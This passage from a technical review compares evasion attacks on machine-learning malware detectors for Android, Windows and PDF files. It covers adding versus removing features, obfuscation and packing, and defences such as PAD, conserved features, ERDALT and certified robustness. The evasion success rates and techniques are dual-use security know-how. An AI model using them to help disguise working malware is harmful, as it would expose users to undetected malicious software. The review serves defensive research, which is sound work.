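| PGD-ℓ1 | Adds and removes | 41.5 | 37.9 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | Adds and removes | 96.0 | 74.0 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | Adds and removes | 48.8 | 97.8 |
| Imitating one of 30 benign apps | Adds and removes | 62.1 | 2.8 |
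| Strongest mixture | Adds and removes | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Reflection | Hides calls | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| String encryption | Hides text | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| Junk code | Adds | 99.3 | 69.5 |
| Reflection, encryption, renaming and junk code | Adds and hides | 99.6 | 34.5 |

The strongest mixture runs five attack methods on each app, keeps the result with the highest loss, and repeats the process on that result up to five times. It got more than 95 percent of the malware past the rFGSM detector. The network hardened with a mixture of attacks did better, catching 63.1 percent of the DREBIN malware and 19.1 percent of the Androzoo malware. This network also flagged 3.7 percent of the benign DREBIN apps, compared with 0.3 percent for the ordinary network.

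The attacks differ in how they search, so the low numbers in the middle of the table should not be attributed to removal. With a perfect search, being allowed to remove features could never make an attack worse, because the attacker could choose not to remove any. Yet on the Androzoo apps, PGD-ℓ∞, which can remove features, got almost nothing past the detector, while BCA, which can only add them, got 61 percent past it. The differences in search must therefore be large enough to hide whatever removal contributes.

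### The closest match between two attacks

BCA and PGD-ℓ1 make a fairer comparison because, in this study, both used the gradient to pick one feature per step and stopped after at most 100 steps. The main difference is that PGD-ℓ1 can also remove features. The next table gives the percentage of malware that each of the six detectors caught.

| Detector | DREBIN, BCA | DREBIN, PGD-ℓ1 | Androzoo, BCA | Androzoo, PGD-ℓ1 |
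|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| rFGSM | 60.8 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 37.9 |
| Adam | 63.4 | 49.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Mixture of attacks | 92.0 | 90.1 | 92.1 | 89.9 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 85.3 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Diversified ensemble | 93.1 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 88.5 |

When attackers could also remove features, the rFGSM detector lost 19 points on the DREBIN apps and one point on the Androzoo apps. The Adam detector lost 14 points on DREBIN and none on Androzoo. The other three hardened detectors lost between one and four points on each collection, probably because their training included PGD-ℓ1 among other attacks.

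These gaps are the best numerical estimate of how removal affects neural network detectors for Android, but they are rough. The two attacks differ in more than the removals, and neither finds the best possible changes. All five hardened detectors were also trained on removals, so the gap might be larger for a detector trained only on additions.

The gaps also can't be larger than the share of apps that additions alone fail to get past the detector. BCA had already got every DREBIN app past the ordinary network by adding features, so removing features couldn't increase evasion there.

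### Plain obfuscation in the same study

Li and Li also ran AVPASS, an obfuscation tool that doesn't use the detector's weights, on the apps themselves. With reflection, each of the six detectors caught the same percentage of the DREBIN apps as before. Only 137 of the 10,000 features recorded calls, and the tool may have redirected few of those. String encryption lowered the rFGSM detector's detection rate by less than three percentage points on either collection.

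The exception was the combination of all four techniques on the Androzoo apps, which reduced the rFGSM detector's rate to 34.5 percent. Junk code, which adds material, had the largest effect of any single technique, reducing the rate to 69.5 percent, while reflection, encryption and renaming each left it above 95 percent. The six detectors' results for the combination are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests that the tool produced only 29 apps.

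Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used the same tool in *MalPurifier* but got a very different result. Their ordinary network caught at most 0.3 percent of the obfuscated DREBIN malware under each of eight techniques, whereas Li and Li's caught at least 90 percent under each of their five. One of the eight techniques mainly alters image files, which the extractor doesn't read. That seems unlikely to hide nearly all the malware, so the low rates may come from a fault in rebuilding the apps or reading their features. Several hardened detectors did much better on the same files, but if there was such a fault, we can learn little about obfuscation from their results.

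### The rFGSM detector in later tests

Two later studies retrained the rFGSM detector, but neither tested a detector trained on additions alone. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, say that their training attack "additionally allows feature removals", and Zhou and colleagues used the same attack with the same settings.

Both studies left out component names and other features that are easy to rename. Both also gave PGD-ℓ1 up to 500 steps but BCA only 100, so the gaps between the two attacks reflect the longer search as well as feature removal. The table shows the percentage of malware that the rFGSM detector caught in each of the three studies.

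| Study | Apps | BCA (adds) | PGD-ℓ1 (adds and removes) | Steps for PGD-ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | DREBIN | 60.8 | 41.5 | 100 |
| Li and Li | Androzoo, 2017 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 100 |
| Li, Cui and colleagues | DREBIN | 47.7 | 44.5 | 500 |
| Li, Cui and colleagues | MalScan, 2011–2018 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 500 |
| Zhou and colleagues | DREBIN | 6.1 | 0.2 | 500 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Androzoo, 2021 | 0.1 | 0 | 500 |

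In all six rows, additions alone did more damage than PGD-ℓ1 did on top of them. In the last three rows, the detector had almost completely failed before the attacker removed anything. Al-Dujaili and colleagues reported a 6.8 percent miss rate when they attacked their own rFGSM detector with BCA. The protection they measured on Windows programs did not carry over to these Android detectors, even against attackers who only add features.

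Across studies that nominally used the same training method and the same attack, the detection rate on DREBIN apps ranged from 6.1 to 60.8 percent. The choice of features and the details of training evidently matter a great deal, so a single retest isn't enough to establish how robust the 2018 method is in general.

### PAD, a detector trained on both kinds of change

PAD is the strongest of the defences trained on feature additions and removals together. It combines the malware detector with a second network that flags feature vectors that appear to have been tampered with. If the second network flags an app that the malware detector classifies as benign, PAD marks the app as uncertain instead of passing it. Training hardens both networks against a combination of attacks.

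Some of PAD's features record reflection, encryption and dynamic loading, so hiding a call with these techniques adds features that the detector can use. The attacks on feature vectors don't have to add these features, so in this respect they are stronger than real attacks.

Li, Cui and colleagues tested PAD on the MalScan collection of 23,196 apps. It detected 89.3 percent of the malware under the BCA attack and 84.9 percent under PGD-ℓ1, but only 53.7 percent when the attack imitated whichever of 30 benign apps worked best. Without an attack, PAD's false alarm rate was 8.6 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for an ordinary network.

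They also turned three of the attacks into real apps, adding features and hiding calls behind reflection but leaving existing manifest features in place. PAD held up well against two of the attacks but much less well against the third, which imitated benign apps. The test of whether the malware still worked was fairly weak, because it compared only which screens opened when software fed random input to the original and altered apps. Of 89 altered DREBIN apps that installed, between 65 and 68 passed, depending on the attack. Some failed because the app checked whether a function's name had changed.

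### How much depends on the search

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked PAD again in 2025 and evaded it in 94.6 percent of cases when they set no limit on the number of changes. Li, Cui and colleagues had reported that PAD caught at least 83.45 percent of the MalScan malware under nearly all the attacks they tried. Those earlier attacks could also remove features, so that ability can't explain the difference.

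A more thorough search can explain much of the difference in results. In the original tests, PGD-ℓ2 ran for up to 200 steps and got 4.1 percent of the MalScan malware past PAD. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran the same attack for 10,000 steps, tuned its settings for each detector, and succeeded in 79.9 percent of cases. They also trained their own copy of PAD, which may account for part of the increase.

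They also isolated the rounding step of the search. Gradient attacks have to round their fractional results to zeros and ones, usually at a fixed threshold or at random, as dFGSM and rFGSM do. The new method sorts the features by how far the attack has moved them, changes them one by one in that order, and queries the detector after each change. It stops as soon as the detector classifies the sample as benign.

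The new rounding raised the success rate of one older attack from 26.1 to 68.4 percent against the rFGSM detector, and from 8.3 to 36.8 percent against PAD. Everything else stayed the same, including the changes the attacker could make to the app. Both increases, about 42 and 29 points, are larger than the widest gap between BCA and PGD-ℓ1 in Li and Li's study, which was 19 points.

MalPurifier uses a network to restore an altered feature vector to its original state before a detector classifies it. Zhou and colleagues report that it caught 95.1 percent of the DREBIN malware without an attack, 90.9 percent under BCA and 99.7 percent under PGD-ℓ1. Detection was higher under PGD-ℓ1 than without an attack, which shows that PGD-ℓ1 failed to find changes that evade the purifier. A better attack might succeed, as happened with PAD.

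### How much depends on the budget

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also report results for the same attack on the same detectors with different limits on the number of changed features. The attack evaded PAD in 36.3 percent of cases with fewer than 10 changes and in 89.8 percent with up to 50. The evasion rate given earlier for the rFGSM detector also rose, from 51 percent with up to ten changes to over 99 percent without a limit.

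An attack that changes many features must mostly add them, because an app can't lose more features than it has. Apps in the DREBIN collection have 48 features on average. Li and Li's strongest mixture changed an average of 2,600 features per app when it attacked the ordinary network, so nearly all of those changes must have been additions. Against the diversified ensemble, the average was 45, so removals could have made up a much larger share.

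Removal is therefore likely to matter most when the attacker can make only a few changes or when the detector gives little weight to added features. Sec-SVM partly meets the second condition, and a monotone detector meets it completely.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these Android studies trained a detector on additions alone and then compared an attacker who may remove features with one who may not. Demontis and colleagues isolated the effect of removal, but on detectors that add up weights. Li and Li came close to isolating it for neural networks, but their networks had already trained on removals. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) describe adversarial training of malware classifiers as "an under-explored area" in other respects too.

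*Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017) already studied six attack strategies that remove malicious features and add benign ones, though for detectors that analyze programs as they run.

The missing test would take a detector trained only on attacks that add features and run the same search method against it twice with the same budget, once with removals forbidden and once with them allowed. The removals would have to leave the malware working, and an attack that hides a call would also have to add any features that hiding it creates. For the original 2018 detector, whose only features are Windows imports, a realistic test would include packing.

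The closest available evidence comes from a study of PDF malware by Chen and colleagues. Their monotone detectors withstood insertions for nearly all the malicious files, but withstood deletions for few of them. They checked every permitted edit, so neither the search method nor the choice of attack can explain the difference. However, many of the deletions would also have destroyed the exploit.

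## Can a guarantee be rebuilt for attackers who remove features?

Researchers have tried four ways to protect a detector against attackers who remove features as well as add them. The approaches differ in what the defender must know in advance and what protection they provide.

| Approach | What the defender has to know | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on removals as well as additions | Which features attackers can remove | Nothing, although measured robustness often improves | More false alarms, especially if the list of removals is too long |
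| Use only features the malware needs | Which features every working version must have | Every verdict of "malicious", if the detector is monotone and the list is right | Poorer detection of ordinary malware |
| Combine features so that removals cancel out | What every available change does to the features | Every verdict of "malicious", against any sequence of the known changes | Some features lose their value as evidence |
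| Certify a limited number of changes | How much an attacker will change | The verdict on a given file, within the limit | No protection beyond the limit |

### Training on removals

The training method of Al-Dujaili and colleagues needs only a small modification. Its search would restore only the retained features, not every original one, and would therefore cover

S(x_ret) = {x̄ ∈ {0,1}^m : x_ret AND x̄ = x_ret}

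instead of S(x). Take the SMS app, whose vector for the permission, the call and the URL is [1, 1, 1]. It has no zeros, so S(x) contains only the app itself. If the attacker can hide the call and the URL, x_ret is [1, 0, 0] and the set has four members. Side effects can shrink it again. Suppose the detector also records reflection, and reflection is the only way to hide the call. Of the eight vectors that keep the permission, the two with neither the call nor reflection are then out of reach.

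If the defender's list of removable features omits one that attackers can hide, training never removes it from the malware examples, and the model may come to depend on it. If the list includes a feature that the malware can't lose, training produces feature vectors that no working malware has and labels them malicious. Some of those vectors may belong to benign programs.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) measured what happens when the list is too long. They hardened two detectors of malicious PDF files, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, whose features record which paths exist in a file's tree of objects. They then attacked the detectors with EvadeML, starting from 100 malicious files. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file, then runs the altered file in a sandbox to check that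 it is still malicious. The table shows the percentage of files for which the attack failed.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 16 | 2 |
| Any feature may appear or disappear | 62 | 70 |
| Features the malware needs stay fixed | 87 | 100 |
| Only features that involve JavaScript stay fixed | 100 | 53 |
| Trained on files altered by EvadeML | 96 | 98 |

Training that allowed any feature to be removed worked worse than training that held a handful fixed, even though it covers a larger set of attacks. The results also depend on which features stay fixed. An expert would probably have chosen the JavaScript features, which were the best of the three choices for SL2013 but the worst for Hidost.

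The detectors in the last row look safest because they were trained on real files from an attack that can delete objects, but most were still vulnerable to an attack that only adds features. When Tong and colleagues attacked them with MalGAN, in most cases every attempt succeeded. Every attempt failed against the detectors trained with the needed features held fixed. So a defender can allow for all the right changes in training and still lose to a combination of additions that the training attack never tried.

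Training on removals works best when few removals are possible. Chen and colleagues retrained a network on malicious PDFs from which they had deleted one whole branch of the tree. It then withstood every possible deletion within one branch for 99.2 percent of the test files, up from 90 percent, with no more false alarms than before. When they retrained with inserted branches instead, the equivalent figure for insertions was zero. The average file has fewer than five branches to delete from, whereas a single inserted branch can contain over a thousand features in any combination.

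### Keeping only the features the malware needs

A monotone detector regains its guarantee if it uses only retained features, but the defender first has to find out which features those are.

Tong and colleagues automated the search. They call a feature conserved if changing it by itself stops the malware from working, and they test for this in three steps:

1. They delete each object from a malicious file in turn and run the result in a sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, the feature is not conserved.
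2. They replace each remaining object with one from a benign file and run the result again. If the file is still malicious, they drop that feature too.
3. They merge the lists from different files. A feature stays on the merged list unless the files that can do without it outnumber those that cannot by at least three to one.

For SL2013, this left 8 of 6,087 features, and for Hidost 7 of 961. A version of SL2013 that used only those 8 features resisted EvadeML on all 100 files. However, it missed 11 percent of ordinary malware at a false alarm rate of 4 percent, which makes it impractical. Benign files often have the same features that malware needs. For example, one of the eight records whether the file has pages.

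The third step weakens any guarantee because a feature can stay on the list even if most of the malicious files could lose it. The first two steps show only that a particular file stops working when it loses an object, not that an attacker has no other way to get the same effect. The list for SL2013 includes more than one place from which a PDF can start a script, so malware that loses one of these features could use another. Chen and colleagues did essentially this when they moved the exploit to evade their monotone detectors. Neither place is necessary by itself, just as neither the SMS permission nor an accessibility service is necessary for reading one-time passwords.

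A conserved feature also protects the defender only if the extractor recognises it. Tong and colleagues tested this on a third detector, a version of PDFRate that records whether certain keywords occur in the file. The PDF format allows more than one spelling of a name, but the extractor recognised only one. When Tong and colleagues respelled a few names in the malware, a detector that used only the four conserved features caught none of it. Berger and colleagues exploited the same kind of flaw to hide permission requests from Androguard.

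A detector that used all 135 features and was trained with the four conserved ones held fixed still caught 98 percent of the respelled malware. That is encouraging, but the attack was the same for every file and did not use the detector's scores. An attacker who combined the respelling with a search for useful additions might evade the detector much more often.

For Android, Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, looked for dependencies between features instead of testing what each app needs. They took Drebin's 10,000 most frequent features, calculated how strongly each pair is correlated in the training apps, and sorted the features into groups. Each group then became a single new feature, which is one if

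σ(Σ w_j x_j) > θ, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

and zero otherwise. The sum runs over the features in the group, w_j measures how closely feature j belongs to it, and θ is a threshold. The idea is that an attacker who adds one stray feature will usually not switch on a whole group.

They altered 500 malicious apps with each of two attacks. The first was Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, adapted to the new features and using full knowledge of the detector. The second, EvadeDroid, uses no knowledge of the detector and submits up to ten versions of each app. The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector caught.

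| Detector | Unaltered malware | Attack with full knowledge | EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 87.2 | 0 | 26.8 |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0 | 6.6 | 31.9 |
| Drebin with grouped features | 77.5 | 13.8 | 87.0 |

The grouped features lowered the detection of unaltered malware by almost ten points, about as much as Sec-SVM did. They stopped most of EvadeDroid's attempts, but an attacker who knew the detector still succeeded with 86 percent of the malware. The on-off groups may explain part of the gap between the two attacks. Most small additions don't change the score, so an attacker who sees only scores learns little from them.

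Both attacks only add code, so the study did not test removals. Under the formula, however, removing a feature can switch a group off. Suppose θ is 0.7 and a group has two members, each with a weight of 0.5. With both present, σ(1) is 0.73 and the group is on. If the attacker hides one, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the group switches off. If the remaining member had a weight of 0.9 instead, the group would stay on, since σ(0.9) is 0.71. Grouping therefore protects against removals only where the remaining features in a group are enough to keep it on.

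The method doesn't make that likely, because features can be correlated without depending on each other. Bostani and colleagues list the features in the group that counts most strongly towards "benign": three component names, three web addresses and one permission. Most of the names and addresses seem to come from one company's software. An attacker can rename components and hide addresses, so the permission is the only one of these features that an app might have to keep.

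### Combining features so that removals cancel out

Gimenez and colleagues give two propositions in support of ERDALT, their method for combining features that an attacker can swap for one another.

Proposition 2 is the converse mentioned earlier, that every robust detector is a monotone one in disguise. If the detector f with the extractor φ is robust, then there are functions g and h such that

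f ∘ φ = (f ∘ h) ∘ (g ∘ φ)

and f ∘ h is monotone. The function g turns the extractor's output into new features, and h turns these back into a vector that f can score. To prove it, rank all feature vectors by their score. Let g give each vector its place in the ranking, and let h return any vector with that place. Going there and back never changes the score, and a higher place always means a higher score.

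(The proof takes for granted that an attacker can't lower the score of a robust detector. Definition 1 rules out only a change of verdict from "malicious" to "benign", so a score could still fall without crossing the threshold. Ranking vectors by verdict instead of score repairs this.)

The proposition implies that defenders can look for better features and a monotone detector without excluding any robust solution. It doesn't help them find one, because the proof builds g from a detector that is already robust.

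ERDALT learns g from examples of attacks. For each example, it calculates the perturbation vector, the altered program's features minus the original's:

δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P)

In the CreateFile example, each replaced call changes the two counts by δ = (−1, +1). A program with three calls to CreateFile and one to CreateFileEx has the counts (3, 1). After two replacements, the counts are (1, 3), and their sum is still 4.

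More generally, suppose a new feature is a weighted sum of the CreateFile and CreateFileEx counts, with weights a and b. Replacing one CreateFile call with CreateFileEx changes the feature by b − a, so the replacement can't lower it if b is at least a. If the attacker can also make the reverse replacement, a must be at least b as well. The weights must then be equal, so the feature can only be a multiple of the sum of the two counts.

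ERDALT has a linear layer L, which calculates many such weighted sums, followed by a monotone network. Training penalises the layer whenever an output is negative for a known perturbation vector. Proposition 3 states that the detector is robust if the set of all perturbation vectors is finite and known during training. If the attacker applies n changes, with perturbation vectors δ₁ to δₙ, then

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

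so no input to the monotone network falls, and neither does the score. This requires L(δ) to be at least zero for every vector, whereas a penalty in training only encourages that.

The cancellation works for counts but can fail for binary features. If an app already uses reflection and the attacker hides its SMS call the same way, the SMS feature drops to zero while the reflection feature stays at one, so the perturbation vector is (−1, 0). A weighted sum then falls unless the SMS call has a weight of zero or less, in which case the call can't count as evidence of malware. The combined feature "calls the SMS function or uses reflection" would stay at one, but a linear layer can't calculate an "or".

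Packing is worse because the features it removes depend on the program. Suppose a packer gives every program the same feature vector c. If a robust detector flags any program the packer can pack, it must also flag c, and therefore every program packed this way, including benign ones. This follows directly from Definition 1, so it applies to every robust detector, not only ERDALT.

### What ERDALT's results cover

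Gimenez and colleagues trained ERDALT on EMBER features and 1,033 altered programs and tested it against the same eight attacks as before. The table compares it with the networks described earlier and with a simpler method that drops every feature that an example attack lowered. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Programs that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
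| Ordinary network | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Monotone network | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary network with the linear layer | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| ERDALT (linear layer and monotone network) | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5 | 100 |
| Random forest without the lowered features | 95.2 | 100 |

ERDALT did better than the ordinary network in both columns, and so did the linear layer alone. Making the network monotone as well raised resistance from 91 to 96 percent but slightly lowered the area under the curve. The random forest did better still, without combined features or monotonicity. Random forests and boosted trees with adversarial training resisted about 95 percent of attacks with no loss of accuracy. The paper's case for ERDALT therefore depends less on its scores than on its structure, which makes it easier to see why it resists an attack.

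The experiment provides little evidence about hidden imports. Its eight attacks come from the software package secml-malware, and Gimenez and colleagues neither list them individually nor report that any removed an import. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) describes four attacks from the same package. These overwrite parts of the file that Windows ignores or append material from benign programs, and none hides an import. Replacing CreateFile is therefore an illustration of the method, and the 96 percent figure comes from attacks of a different kind.

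The random forest's perfect score has the same limitation. If the examples had included packed programs, the method would have had to drop the imports that packing hides, and the forest might have detected much less malware with the remaining features.

### Certifying a limited number of changes

A defender who can't list every change an attacker could make can try to limit the amount of change instead. A certificate is a proof that a detector's verdict on a given file stays the same under every change up to some size, including changes nobody has thought of.

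Chen and colleagues measured the size of an attack as the number of branches directly under the root of a PDF's tree that the attacker alters. To cover a deletion within one branch, they let each of the file's features in that branch take any value from zero to one. They then calculated the range of outputs the network could give and used the worst output in training, alongside the ordinary loss. The calculated range can be too wide, but it always includes every possible output, so if the verdict is the same across the range, no such deletion can change it. The next table shows the percentage of malicious test files for which they could prove that the verdict stays the same.

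| Detector | False alarms | Delete in one branch | Delete in two | Insert in one | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07 | 90.3 | 49.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78 | 7.7 | 0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Retrained on sample deletions and insertions | 0.15 | 98.5 | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the worst case for one branch | 0.56 | 99.7 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 0 |
| The same, plus insertions anywhere | 1.89 | 99.0 | 58.6 | 99.0 | 89.0 |

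The network in the last row comes closest in these studies to restoring a guarantee. It has about as many false alarms as the monotone detector and withstands unlimited insertions for somewhat fewer files, but it also withstands deletions in one branch for almost every file.

Each column covers only one kind of edit, so none covers an attacker who deletes from one branch and inserts into others. Chen and colleagues ran such an attack, using a genetic search that kept the malware working. It eventually evaded the network in the fourth row with every file, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with at most 133 for the ordinary network. After three weeks, a version adapted to the network in the last row had still failed on 44 percent of the files.

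These certificates also apply only to checked files, and new malware may differ. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by several of the same authors, proves properties for all possible inputs. One property concerns low-cost features, which attackers can easily change in either direction. If the detector is at least, say, 98 percent confident that an input is malicious, no change to these features may turn the verdict into "benign". During training, a verifier searches for an input that breaks this rule and the model adjusts to correct it. This repeats until the verifier finds no more such inputs.

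This is a compromise between keeping removable features and dropping them. Suppose the detector in the SMS example raises an alarm at a score of 4 and counts as confident at 5.5. Changes to the easily changed features may then lower a confident score by at most 1.5 in total. Hiding a call or URL could still let a borderline app escape detection, but an app with a confident score would still raise an alarm. The 2021 paper tested its method on websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency and on Twitter spam, but not on programs. Satisfying five such properties at once lowered the detection rate for spam accounts by 5.4 percent and raised false alarms by 0.1 percent.

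### Certificates from random deletion

Huang and colleagues certify a detector that reads a Windows program's raw bytes instead of a list of features. Their method, RS-Del, deletes each byte with probability p, typically 99.5 percent, and classifies the remaining bytes with a neural network. It repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions and returns the majority classification.

An attacker who changes r bytes affects a vote only if at least one of them survives the deletion. The chance that all r disappear is p^r, so the share of "malicious" votes, μ, can fall by no more than 1 − p^r. With a simple majority, the verdict is safe as long as μ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half, which gives

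r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p

At p = 0.995, the limit is 138 bytes if every vote is "malicious" and 101 bytes if 90 percent are. The proof covers inserted, deleted and altered bytes, although the method only deletes them. Because the votes are a sample, each certificate holds with 95 percent probability.

Huang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on new benign files and malware from Al-Dujaili and colleagues' collection. Their certified network was 96.5 percent accurate, compared with 98.9 percent for an ordinary network, and the median certificate covered changes of up to 137 bytes, about 0.06 percent of the file. For 91 percent of the files, the verdict was correct and certified against changes of up to 128 bytes. Raising p to 99.9 percent increased the median to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7 percent. On a second, larger collection, accuracy fell by 12 points even with a median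 of only 68 bytes.

Huang and colleagues defend small distances by arguing that many attacks work through a series of small edits, so a longer distance takes the attacker more effort. They also found that 83 percent of the matches from a widely used set of hand-written detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Gimenez and colleagues reject such limits as unrealistic for malware. An altered photograph has to look unchanged to a person, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so an attacker can freely change millions of them.

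Published attacks support both views. Two attacks that edit only the file's header changed a median of 17 and 58 bytes, well within the certified distance. Others changed 17 and 35 kilobytes, and one that appends parts of benign programs changed 2.1 megabytes. Beyond its certified distance, RS-Del reduced the appending attack's success rate on the first collection to 54 percent, from 99 percent against the ordinary network, but increased it on the second to 100 percent, from 76 percent.

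### Why a certified distance does not reach packing

An attacker who patches the finished file might be able to hide a single import by changing no more than 137 bytes, but packing exceeds that limit because it changes almost the whole file. Huang and colleagues did not test packing, but their formula shows why a certificate covering more bytes would not solve the problem.

The figures above imply a typical file of roughly 250,000 bytes. At p = 0.995, the network receives about 1,250 bytes in each vote and the certificate covers changes to at most 138. To cover more changes, the method has to delete more of the file. With a simple majority, the number of bytes received per vote times the number covered is always about 0.7 times the file's length. A certificate for changes to a tenth of the file would therefore leave about seven bytes per vote, and one for changes to the whole file would leave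 less than one. A voting rule that favours the verdict "malicious" extended the median certificate for malware to 582 bytes, which is still far too short.

The defender could use a larger unit of change and count packing as one change, much as Chen and colleagues count any edit within a branch. Packed malware would then be only a small distance from the original, but to keep detecting it, the detector would again have to flag every benign program that looks the same once packed.
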